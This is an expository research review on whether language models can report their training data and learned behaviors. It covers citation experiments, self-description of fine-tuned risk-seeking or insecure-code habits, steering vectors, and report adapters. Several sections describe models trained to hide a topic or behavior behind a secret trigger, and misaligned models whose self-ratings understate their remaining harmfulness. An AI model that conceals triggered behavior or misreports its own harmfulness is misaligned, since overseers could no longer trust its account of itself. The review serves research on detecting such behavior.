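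To cite well, the model also needed to train on extra copies of each document with the sentences shuffled. Copying individual facts into other documents, instead of shuffling sentences, improved its answers but not its citations. Varied text had also helped models use the descriptions of Pangolin, but for citation, the varied text had to keep each document's facts together with its identifier.

A model could partly guess these identifiers, since a question about Lora Johnston suggests one containing "joh". But the team found that questions about different people with the same surname led to very different lists of likely identifiers, with an average overlap of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A run with random eight-digit numbers as identifiers is more convincing, because the question gave no clue to the number. The model still chose the right one for 39.8 percent of its correct answers, whereas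 a blind guess among 100,000 documents would almost never succeed.

These citations depend on what the model trained on, but the identifiers are themselves part of the training text. If the researchers had swapped the identifiers of two documents, a well-trained model would presumably give the swapped ones. It would have learned which label appeared next to a fact, much as the models in *Taken out of context* learned something about TechNews from its name in the text. This is enough to produce accurate citations when the labels are accurate, but it doesn't let the model name the source of a fact it learned from an unlabeled document.

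### Citing real documents

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on longer and messier texts. They continued the pretraining of Qwen-2.5 models on 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, the web archive Common Crawl and research papers, plus invented documents written after the models' training cutoff. They identified documents by title instead of by code. The table gives the percentage of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations that were correct.

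| How the model learned the titles | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Research papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only taught to cite, with no further training on the documents | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title added at the end of each passage | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title added after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Active indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Repeating the title throughout the document had worked on TinyLlama's uniform biographies, but it almost completely failed on research papers and invented documents. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the way real documents spread out and rephrase their facts. Their own method, active indexing, adds about seven times as much generated text as the original documents contained. Some of this text is questions that name a document and ask about its contents, and the rest is answers that combine facts from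 several documents and cite each one. This trains the model to go from title to fact and from fact to title, which should help with the reversal curse. In tests on the invented documents, citations were still improving when the generated text reached 16 times the size of the original.

The Wikipedia figures suggest that a model can often cite correctly without having trained on labeled documents. Wikipedia titles are mostly the names of the things the articles describe, so a model answering a question about the Eiffel Tower can correctly cite "Eiffel Tower". With three examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 23.0 on the Wikipedia questions. On research papers, it scored 93.0 for answer accuracy and zero for citations. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.1, because the team restricted the Qwen models to titles in the collection and couldn't do the same for a commercial model.

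To check whether active indexing also relied on guessable titles, the team trained a model on the invented documents alone. For each question, they ranked all 6,822 titles by how close they were in meaning to the question and its answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average. The model's citations were correct 55.9 percent of the time when the correct title ranked near the top and 40.0 percent when it ranked far down. Guessing from the title therefore helped, but the model had also learned which facts belonged to which documents.

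A model that can name a document it is shown may still be unable to name the source of its own answer. One model was trained repeatedly on the invented documents with only their titles added. It produced the right title 74.6 percent of the time when given a full document, but only 6.0 percent of the time when given a question and its own answer. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2 and 54.2 percent.

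For the Wikipedia and Common Crawl questions, Huang and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the cited document supported the claim. Such a citation helps a reader check an answer, but it doesn't establish that the model learned the claim from that document. Qwen's original pretraining data probably contained many of the same facts. The invented documents are better evidence because their facts had no other source.

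Neither citation experiment measured how often a model names a source when it has none. Both teams forced the models they trained to choose from the identifiers in the training collection, so a model could cite the wrong document but could not invent one. Researchers could measure this by asking about facts that appeared only in documents withheld from training, letting the model answer "no source", and counting any document it names as a false report.

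### Inferring exposure from answers about a person

Researchers can also ask a model about the subject of its training documents and infer from its answers what it trained on. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) give a model a person's name and 20 clues, then ask who the person is. The clues are other names and terms that appear with the person in a Wikipedia article. They ask the question many times, using tactics adapted from police interviewing, such as reordering the clues, giving only some of them, revealing them one at a time, or replacing one with a false clue.

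A separate program measures how similar the answers are to one another. A model trained on texts about a person should keep returning to the same facts, while other models should produce a different story each time. Zhu and Yang trained a classifier on the similarity scores of 1,600 names that they knew to be in or absent from the training data, and tested it on another 400. For OpenLLaMA-7B, an open model pretrained on a public dataset, the best version classified 93.0 percent of the people correctly. Another version detected 72.5 percent of the people in the training data at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Accuracy for organizations was lower, at most 83.8 percent.

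Here the model only answers questions about who a person is, and the researchers infer exposure from the pattern across its answers. Neither the questions nor the answers are about the model's training. The classifier doesn't check whether the answers are true, so it would probably count a person as part of the training data if the model gave the same false biography every time. This is a membership inference test carried out through conversation, so its accuracy doesn't measure whether the model can report its own training.

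The comparison names also pose a problem. Zhu and Yang made each one by joining the first half of one real name to the second half of another, and took its clues from unrelated Wikipedia pages. The clues for a real person all came from one article, so a model might answer more consistently about real people partly because their clues fit together. Responses from the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct often described the clues for an invented name as looking like a random assortment. Researchers could avoid this problem in a planted-document experiment by inventing people with equally coherent lives, training the model on documents about a random half of them, and giving the same kind of clues for everyone.

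### Asking whether a document was in the training data

The most direct test would be to show a model a document and ask, "Were you trained on this?" Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that does this with both planted and withheld documents and scores the answers. They could score the answers with hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′, but existing work measures recognition in other ways.

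*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) has the closest design, adapted from a 1967 experiment on human memory. Orhan took recent sentences from four blogs, fine-tuned models on 600 of them, and paired each with a new sentence from the same blogs. A model "recognized" the trained sentence if it found that sentence more predictable than its partner. After a single exposure, almost all of the 19 models, the largest with 13 billion weights, recognized the trained sentences very accurately. They still did well when the partner was a paraphrase, or the same sentence with a word changed, such as "obligation" to "duty".

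This is far better than the results for OLMo 2, where a document's probability under the trained model barely separated planted from withheld text. But Orhan chose the training settings that gave the best memory performance, trained the models on only the 600 sentences, and tested them immediately afterwards. The version of the test that used lists of random words may also have been easier than it looks. After one exposure, those lists were more predictable to the models than new, ordinary sentences. But the ordinary sentences had become less predictable, so training may partly have made random words in general more predictable.

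In Orhan's experiments, the researcher compares two numbers, and the model never has to say anything about either sentence. Reading the answer from a model's activations has the same limitation. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained probes to distinguish texts in the post-training data of Tulu 3, an open chat model, from other texts. The best probe ranked a trained text above an untrained one about 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The activations contain a weak signal that a researcher can extract, but the model might not be able to use it when answering a question.

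Models can answer some questions about where an item came from. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* had models read some words and generate others, then asked them which were which. In one format, Llama 3.3 70B was always right about the words it had read, while Gemma 3 12B did no better than chance. Most errors came after a model had failed to reproduce the word correctly. However, the words were part of the current conversation, so a model could look back at them, which it can't do with its training data.

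Banaei and colleagues have most of what a yes/no experiment would need. They have thousands of matched pairs of planted and withheld documents, and their model can answer questions because they put it through AI2's full post-training. But they scored the finished model on the raw text of the documents, without a chat prompt. They plan to release the models and the documents, which would let other researchers ask the model whether it was trained on each document. Researchers could start with the papers planted eight times, because comparison with the second model identified most of them at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If the chat model answered "yes" equally often for those papers and their withheld partners, it would have retained the papers without being able to report them.

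## Describing a behavior learned from examples

Behavioral self-awareness is a model's ability to describe a behavior it learned from examples that never name it. In the standard experiment, researchers fine-tune a model on choices between lotteries, such as a certain $50 or a 50% chance of $120. The correct answer is always the riskier option, but no example labels any option as risky. The researchers then ask the model about its attitude to risk in a fresh conversation. The model shows behavioral self-awareness if it calls itself risk-seeking.

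Betley and colleagues published the first results of this kind in January 2025. Their models, fine-tuned to seek or avoid risk, could report the tendency with significant accuracy, according to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls the ability unreliable in models that have not been trained to report their learned behaviors.

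The statement "I am risk-seeking" describes the model's current behavior without mentioning its training data. Whether the model could connect its behavior to that data depends partly on what fine-tuning changes inside the model.

### Three behaviors and a very small adapter

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that produces such descriptions. They used three behaviors from the original study. Gemma 2 9B learned to choose risky lotteries, and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B learned to write insecure code. Gemma 2 27B learned a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first or letting the player guess which word it is.

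The team then asked the models questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Is the code you write vulnerable?" In one question about the game, the team listed ten words and asked which one the model wanted the user to say. The table gives the percentage of answers that correctly described the trained behavior.

| What the team changed | Lotteries | Code | Game with "ring" | Game with "spring" |
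|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter on every layer | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Fixed vector extracted from an adapter | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Fixed vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

A rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, has one column of numbers for B and one row for A. Applied to a single layer, it did about as well as an adapter that altered the whole model, except in the game, where it did somewhat worse. The comparison slightly favors the small adapter because the team reported its results from the best layer for each behavior.

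The results don't include the models' answers to the same questions before fine-tuning. That baseline would be useful because *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' statements about themselves are largely generic. The nearest substitute is a test in which the team applied a vector from one behavior to questions about another. The lottery vectors produced "insecure" answers about code at most 22 percent of the time, and the code vectors produced "risky" answers about lotteries at most 11 percent of the time. The high figures in the table are therefore probably not just the models' usual answers.

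### What adding a constant vector does

At each layer, a model's activations for a token form a list of several thousand numbers. If h is this list, adding a steering vector v gives

h′ = h + v,

with the same v whatever the text is about. The simplest case is a vector added just before the model chooses its next word. The model scores each possible word t by multiplying h with a list of numbers u_t that belongs to that word, so the new score is

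u_t · h′ = u_t · h + u_t · v.

The last term doesn't depend on the prompt, so the vector raises or lowers each word's score by a fixed amount in every conversation. Suppose it raises the score of "risk" by 3 more than that of "safety". This multiplies the odds of "risk" over "safety" by e³, or about 20. If those are the only two answers, a model that answered "risk" 20 percent of the time would now do so about 83 percent of the time.

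This could explain the self-description but not the choices. When the lotteries are labeled A and B, either can be the riskier one, so a fixed push towards "A" would often be wrong. The vector has to enter at an earlier layer so that later layers can combine it with the details of the prompt.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose that the original model already has an internal representation of risk, which it uses in many tasks. In their account, fine-tuning on lotteries finds a vector that strengthens this representation, because doing so improves the model's predictions on the lotteries. The model also uses the representation when it answers questions about itself, so its self-description changes too, although no training example rewarded that.

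To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a rank-64 adapter on one layer of Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the vectors the adapter added to the activations at 20 positions in a training example and at 20 positions in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In almost all of the 780 pairs of these vectors, the two lay along nearly the same line. A rank-64 adapter can add vectors in many directions, so this result was not guaranteed. By contrast, Bozoukov and colleagues' rank-1 adapter could only add multiples of one vector, because for any input x, BAx is the column B multiplied by the single number Ax. Their steering results mainly show that this number doesn't need to vary with the text.

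Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, with no adapter, and these did at least as well as the adapters on the risk questions. For a model trained to avoid risk, the ten words the adapter's vector favored most included "cautious", "lowering", "clarinet" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

The same explanation seems to work for the models that identified City 50337 from distances, if the vector is added only where the label appears. In a similar task with hidden functions, training runs that differed only in their random seed produced vectors that were not very similar, so several different internal changes can apparently lead to the same description.

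The term "self-awareness" may suggest more than this mechanism requires. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a report as introspective only if the model first represents that it is in a certain state, instead of translating the state directly into words. A vector that strengthens "risk" everywhere could produce the answer "risk" by direct translation, without the model representing anything about its own choices. The vector experiments don't rule out such a representation, but they make it unnecessary for explaining the answers.

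Bozoukov and colleagues also tested whether the vectors for different behaviors shared a part that might be a general ability to describe oneself. They trained one copy of Qwen on lotteries and another on insecure code. The vectors from the two copies were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities from −0.27 to 0.19 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). After the researchers removed whatever the lottery vectors had in common with the code vectors, at least 92 percent of the answers about risk were still correct. This fits the idea that fine-tuning supplies only the content, such as risk or insecurity, and that the original model can already answer questions about itself.

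### When behavior and description come apart

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found that a model's behavior and its description of that behavior are easy to separate. If one vector always controlled both, the model's account of itself could hardly be wrong. The researchers built steering vectors in several ways, added them to four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights without fine-tuning the models, and measured the effects on two gambling games and two questionnaires.

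Vectors built from descriptions of personalities, such as a person who "seeks thrills and adventure", changed the questionnaire answers clearly more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 tests, but changed the gambling in none of 40. Vectors built from a model's own decisions in a game changed the gambling in all 16 tests but hardly affected the questionnaires. Adding one vector of each kind with opposite signs made a model report more caution while it took more risks, or the reverse, in 69 to 89 percent of attempts, depending on the model.

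This is hard to reconcile with the lottery results, where training on choices alone did change the description. One possible reason is that the game vectors were very specific. A vector built from one game kept only 7 percent of its effect in the other, so it may have encoded something like "turn over more cards" instead of a preference for risk. Wang and colleagues' training examples covered varied scenarios, and a general representation of risk would help with all of them. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can strengthen a connection that is weak in the original model. In that case, how well a model describes a learned behavior would depend on how varied the examples were.

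Models fail more clearly at describing behaviors that depend on a narrow trigger. Wang and colleagues trained models to choose the risky option when the prompt contained a certain trigger and the safe option otherwise. The models did this almost perfectly on new examples, but when asked about the hidden condition, they did worse than they had before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues had more success with the same task, but *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) also found that models with five kinds of triggered behavior almost never identified the trigger unless trained to do so.

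A question about the model's attitude to risk normally doesn't contain the trigger. Without the trigger, the model chooses the safe option, so "I am cautious" accurately describes its behavior in that conversation. To mention the exception, the model would need to represent the trigger condition as a fact about its behavior, and nothing in the training examples requires that. A researcher who relies on self-descriptions would therefore miss the triggered behavior for the same reason that ordinary testing misses it.

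A model can also fail to report a behavior that applies everywhere. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on recipes in which a program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with substitutes. The fine-tuned model left out all five ingredients in about 90 percent of dishes, up from 4 percent before training. When asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five. The original model, which did not have the habit, named 0.48. Reinforcement learning that rewarded recipes without the five ingredients produced about the same level of avoidance, and the resulting model named an average of 0.07.

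The formula for steering suggests why this case is harder than the lotteries. Training on risky choices makes the word "risk" more likely, which helps the model describe itself, whereas training a model never to write "garlic" makes less likely the very word it needs to report what it avoids. The fine-tuned models seemed less likely to name the avoided ingredients in other contexts too. Asked what a professional chef would use, they named at least one of the five ingredients for 36 percent of dishes, or 14 percent after reinforcement learning, compared with 93 percent before training. When Agarwal instead asked which ingredients the model would use itself, the answers predicted which of the five it would leave out of its recipes 88 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a guess based on averages. The model could describe its cooking fairly well as long as it didn't have to name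 what was missing. This is one small model and one habit, but it shows that the wording of the question can determine whether a learned behavior seems reportable.

### Stating preferences as numbers

A model that calls itself risk-seeking has chosen between two or three possible descriptions. Plunkett and colleagues tested much more detailed reports. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos, which differed in five attributes such as size and ceiling height. The team drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Macbeth then chose the condo with the higher total

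ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅,

where each ω is a weight and each x is the condo's value on that attribute. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was −40, a high ceiling counted against a condo.

The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The examples gave the two options and the choice but never the weights. The team then had the models make new choices for each decision-maker and calculated the weights that best explained those choices. The calculated weights came close to the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

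In separate conversations, the team asked the models to imagine being Macbeth choosing a condo and to state how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without making a choice. The correlation between the stated weights and those the models actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the mini model. For the original models, which had not trained on the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 on the same questions, so the fine-tuned models were not just guessing what most people want from a condo. Even so, a correlation of 0.54 means the stated weights accounted for only about 29 percent of the variation in the real ones.

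The team then trained the models to report by fine-tuning them on the correct weights for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for the mini model. Reports about preferences that the team had never trained in also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the mini model. The models had evidently learned something about reporting that applied beyond the weights they were trained on.

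A single constant vector can't explain these results, because the models had to give different weights for Macbeth and for the other 99 characters. Each name might activate its own vector, as the label "City 50337" seems to, but the team couldn't check this without access to GPT-4o's activations. They also leave open whether the models were introspecting. Training on Macbeth's choices might have taught the models to state his weights as a side effect, without their examining how they choose. Distinguishing introspection from this side effect would require a test of privileged access, meaning knowledge that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

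### Self-ratings as training makes a model worse and then better

If self-descriptions depend on a model's current behavior, they should change again when further training reverses that behavior. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in many unrelated situations. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers to the same questions, or on secure code.

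At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were to 320 provocative prompts. They also asked the models which of two actions they would prefer in various situations, and had them rate their own harmfulness. For one of these ratings, they asked an unrelated question and told the model to answer in one language if it was a harmless model and in another if it was a harmful one. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table averages over the three model sizes. Before any fine-tuning, the models scored close to zero.

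| Latest training | Harmfulness of answers | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The models rated themselves as more harmful after the harmful training and less harmful after the corrective training. Across the 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that researchers can get useful safety information by asking a model about itself, but they warn against relying on this alone.

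In the second row of the table, the trivia models' self-ratings fell by more than three quarters after they were trained on correct answers, but their measured harmfulness fell by only about 40 percent. The largest model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, so the two smaller ones must still have averaged about 0.55, down from 0.67 before the correction. Someone who asked those models whether the correction had worked would have received a misleadingly positive answer.

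Part of this gap may come from how the team measured harmfulness. They generated ten answers to each prompt and counted only the worst, whereas the self-ratings were averages. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten would produce at least one in a set of ten 65 percent of the time, so the worst-answer score falls slowly as a model improves. Still, the smaller models' stated intentions and self-ratings returned towards normal while their worst answers remained bad, and a safety test would need to detect such cases.

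The team also points out that a model's description of itself as harmful may be just another behavior that the fine-tuning produced. Training on wrong trivia answers may make a model more likely to give harmful answers of every kind, including calling itself harmful. The constant-vector explanation implies much the same. It would also make the reversal unsurprising, since the second round of training would weaken both the vector and the self-description it produces.

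### From a disposition to the training data

None of these models had to say which documents they had trained on. Someone might still hope to get from "I am risk-seeking" to "I was trained on risky choices" by an argument like this:

1. The model describes itself as risk-seeking.
2. The description is accurate, because the model does choose risky options.
3. The model became risk-seeking through fine-tuning.
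4. Only fine-tuning on risky choices would have made it risk-seeking.
5. Therefore, the model was fine-tuned on risky choices.

Researchers can check the second premise by giving the model some lotteries, and Kocielnik and colleagues' steered models show that it can be false. Researchers can check the third by testing the model from before fine-tuning, which the fine-tuned model usually can't do itself. But the conclusion also requires the fourth premise, which is false because a disposition can have many causes.

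A model could also become risk-seeking from documents stating that it likes risk, just as GPT-3 learned to reply in German as Pangolin from descriptions alone. Its behavior and self-description might then match those of a model trained on lottery choices, even though its training data contained no choices.

A model can also pick up a trait from unrelated text, which is called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told one copy of a model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a second copy on the numbers. For many animals, the second copy began to name that animal as its favorite. The instruction had acted on the first copy roughly like a steering vector, and training on the numbers gave the second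 copy a similar vector.

If the second copy reported that its training data had been about cats, it would be wrong, although its liking for cats did come from that data. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only when they trained with low-rank adapters, and it mostly requires both copies to come from the same original model. It also didn't occur for some animals, including raccoons and giraffes. It is therefore unlikely to explain most of models' dispositions. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that earlier researchers reliably produced it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so it isn't limited to small open models.

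Emergent misalignment provides a more common kind of counterexample. Vaugrante and colleagues' models rated themselves as more harmful both after training on trivia and after training on code. The statement "I am harmful" therefore doesn't show which of the two a model was trained on, and nothing in it suggests trivia.

A model's activations may contain more information about its training data than its self-description does. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted misalignment vectors from models trained on different harmful datasets. The vectors for bad medical advice and risky financial advice were very similar (average cosine similarity 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). A researcher with access to the activations might therefore be able to tell the code model from the medical one, though perhaps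 not the medical one from the financial one. Li and colleagues also found that misaligned models behaved worst on prompts that resembled their training data, so testing a model on many topics could help narrow down what it was trained on. A model that could describe where it behaves badly would likewise give a better clue than one that only calls itself harmful.

As with implanted beliefs, a disposition is better evidence of its cause when little else could have produced it. Many kinds of training could make a model call itself risk-seeking, but a model that gives Macbeth's five random weights almost certainly trained on something that depended on those weights. It could have inferred them from his choices or trained on a list of them, and we can't tell which from the correct numbers alone. Plunkett and colleagues' experiment used both kinds of data. For half of the characters in each round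 of reporting practice, the models trained on the stated weights as well as on the choices.

Bozoukov and colleagues asked one question that comes close to asking for a training report. They told the model that they had fine-tuned it to behave in a particular way when choosing between two lotteries, and asked which way that was. The question already mentioned the fine-tuning and the lotteries, so the model only had to add "risky", which it could do from its disposition alone. When the team added a steering vector to the original model without changing its weights, the steered model gave the expected answers to the questions about risk just as often as the fine-tuned one. A model that had become risk-seeking from written descriptions or number sequences would probably answer "risky" too, but its answer would be false as a report about training on lotteries.

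## Training a model to say what it was fine-tuned on

The models that called themselves risk-seeking had no practice answering questions about their training. Diff Interpretation Tuning gives a model that practice. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned thousands of copies of one model, each on different invented material. They then trained a single extra adapter that makes any of these copies answer a question about its fine-tuning, and tested it on copies they had kept out of the adapter's training. We call it a report adapter, to distinguish it from the adapters that hold the fine-tuning itself. Goel and colleagues have also called it an introspection adapter, the name used in later work.

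### Asking about a weight difference

The general task is to correctly answer a question about how a fine-tuned model differs from the original model M, given both models. As in other planted-document experiments, researchers know the answer because they choose it first and then build a model to fit it. For the answer "Harry Potter", they have another language model answer questions as a Harry Potter fan, then fine-tune M on those answers.

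Each training example for the report adapter is a triplet (Mᵢ, qᵢ, yᵢ), where Mᵢ is a fine-tuned model, qᵢ is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and yᵢ is the true answer. Training adjusts the report adapter A to minimize

L(A) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ −log P(yᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁),

where n is the number of triplets, yᵢ,ₜ is token t of the true answer, and P is the probability given by model Mᵢ with A added. If an answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, that example contributes −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92. The fine-tuned models themselves stay fixed, and all of them share the same A.

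In each experiment, every model was asked the same question, so only the weight difference from fine-tuning could indicate the right answer. An adapter that ignored this difference could do no better than give every topic equal probability. With 4,660 equally common topics, its loss would be at least ln 4,660, or about 8.4.

It could still do this by memorizing some quirk of each training model along with the answer, which would not help with new models. In an experiment on Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, a report adapter trained on only 4 models scored 1.19 out of 5 on new ones, about the same as using no report adapter. The score rose to 3.24 with 72 training models, 4.49 with 582 and 4.78 with 4,660. Memorizing gets harder as the number of training models grows, while a shared routine works for all of them. One such routine would be to find the subject that fine-tuning has made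 most prominent and name it. This is plausible because all the copies started from the same model and probably represent most subjects in similar ways.

At each layer, the model with both adapters computes

Wx + BᵢAᵢx + BAx,

where x is the layer's input, W is the original weight matrix, BᵢAᵢ is the weight difference and BA is the report adapter. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, object that the last term depends only on x, so the report adapter can't separately process what the fine-tuning contributed at that layer. This is a real restriction, but it doesn't cut the report adapter off from the weight difference, because the input to every later layer already includes the effects of fine-tuning on the earlier ones. Goel and colleagues name a related weakness, which is that the combined model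 has no access to the original model for comparison.

### Recovering a headline from a hundred stories

The news experiment is the closer of the two to a planted-document experiment. GPT-4o-mini wrote 8,860 headlines, including the one about the Vancouver dragon boat race, and 100 stories for each. The team instructed it to write in a given role, such as a skeptical thinker, to cover only a few words of the headline in each sentence, and to add filler in between. They then fine-tuned one model per headline to produce that headline's stories when prompted with "Please generate a short news story."

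Fine-tuning each copy of Qwen3-4B took about four seconds on one high-end graphics processor and cost a fifth of a cent, so the team could afford 8,760 models for training the report adapter and another 100, chosen at random, for testing it. The stories cost about $120 in total, far more than the fine-tuning.

They asked each test model, "What news headline have you been trained on?" and had OpenAI's o4-mini compare the answer with the true headline. A score of 1 means the two are completely different, 4 means they share a main idea and 5 means they are nearly identical. The team compared the report adapter with three methods that use the fine-tuned model alone:

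- **Plain question.** They asked the same question without the report adapter, and o4-mini turned the answer into a guess at the headline.
- **Twenty questions.** They asked for a one-sentence summary of the news stories in the model's latest training, worded in 20 ways, and o4-mini guessed from all the answers.
- **Generated story.** They had the model write one story in response to its training prompt, and o4-mini summarized it as a headline.

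| Method | Qwen3-4B, average score | Qwen3-4B, nearly identical | Gemma3-4B, average score | Gemma3-4B, nearly identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Twenty questions | 1.98 | 3% | 2.25 | 8% |
| Generated story | 3.65 | 10% | 4.11 | 25% |
| Report adapter | 4.22 | 46% | 4.56 | 66% |

The plain question got the lowest possible score for all 100 test models of both kinds. The report adapter did far better, but so did the generated story, which needed no training in reporting. The report adapter's answers scored at least 4 in 85 percent of cases for Qwen3-4B and 91 percent for Gemma3-4B, close to the generated story's 77 and 90 percent. The report adapter's answers were better mainly in their details.

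Goel and colleagues attribute that advantage to the stories, which sometimes left out details of the headline or added others. The report adapter had also trained on 8,760 headlines by GPT-4o-mini, so it had learned what such a headline usually includes, while o4-mini saw only five examples. The baseline used one story per model, and looking for what ten stories had in common might remove many of the stray details. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the report adapter finds information an outsider couldn't get by having the model write stories.

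When the Gemma model with the report adapter is wrong about its training, its answers read just like its correct ones, so a reader couldn't tell from the wording that they are false. For a headline about a coalition that got armed officers removed from schools, the model answered that a coalition had got school uniforms removed. For one about officials who took money from library renovation to repair roads, it answered that they had delayed road repairs. The judge scored these answers 2 and 3.

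The question also isn't quite accurate, because no test model had trained on its headline. The team kept the headline out of the stories, so the literally correct answer was "none". Training taught the report adapter to summarize the stories and present the summary as a headline. The high scores are evidence that a model can describe the content of its fine-tuning data, but not that it can distinguish a text it trained on from a summary of that text. Finding one planted document among many would be a much harder test, since here all 100 stories covered one event and made up the whole fine-tuning set.

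### Naming a topic hidden behind a code

In the other experiment, the team gave each model a favorite topic that it revealed only after a secret code. They generated the training answers by telling GPT-4o-mini to be a big fan of the topic and refer to it in every reply. One model's topic was the NBA. When a message began with "Your SEP code is 432" and any three more digits, then asked whether language models are smart, the model compared them to star basketball players. Without the code, or with a wrong one, it answered like an ordinary assistant.

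The team trained this behavior on 270 questions with two kinds of loss. When the code was right, the model had to predict the fan's answer. Otherwise, the loss measured how far its next-token probabilities had moved from the original model's, and messages with no code counted five times as much as the rest. This taught each model to hide its topic unless the message contained the right code.

The experiment used 4,660 models to train the report adapter and 100 to test it. The model o4-mini guessed the topic from the replies to 20 ordinary questions that didn't mention training.

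| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Twenty questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Plain question with the code | 3.28 | 4.09 |
| Twenty questions with the code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Report adapter, no code | 4.76 | 4.82 |

The report adapter did as well without the code as an investigator who knew it. The team also let GPT-5.1 question the original and fine-tuned models side by side up to 20 times. This revealed the topic less often than asking the fixed list of 20 questions, and even 100 attempts on Qwen3-4B hardly helped. GPT-5.1 did well when the team told it the code.

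The report adapter also worked with triggers other than SEP codes. It scored 4.66 on Qwen3-4B models whose trigger was an invisible character at the start of a message, and 4.58 when that character could be anywhere in the message. It also worked on fine-tuning adapters with ranks up to 64, although it had trained only on rank 1. For models whose fine-tuning had changed all the weights, the average score was 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but 2.75 for Qwen3-4B. Those Qwen models had learned their topics, since asking them 20 questions with the code still produced a score of 4.53.

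### No transfer between the two tasks

If the report adapter gave a model a general view of its own fine-tuning, an adapter trained to report topics should also help somewhat with reporting headlines. Goel and colleagues tested this by swapping the topic and headline adapters. They prompted each adapter with the question it was trained on, then had o4-mini convert topic answers into headlines and headline answers into topics so that the format would not affect the result.

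| Report adapter trained on | Qwen3-4B, topic models | Qwen3-4B, news models | Gemma3-4B, topic models | Gemma3-4B, news models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None (plain question) | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

On the other task, each adapter did little better than no adapter. The mapping it had learned worked for topics and events that were not in its training data, but only for one kind of fine-tuning. One explanation is that each adapter had learned to trigger the habit its training models shared, which was telling a story in one case and talking like a fan in the other, and to turn the result into a short answer. It would then have nothing to trigger in a model with a different habit.

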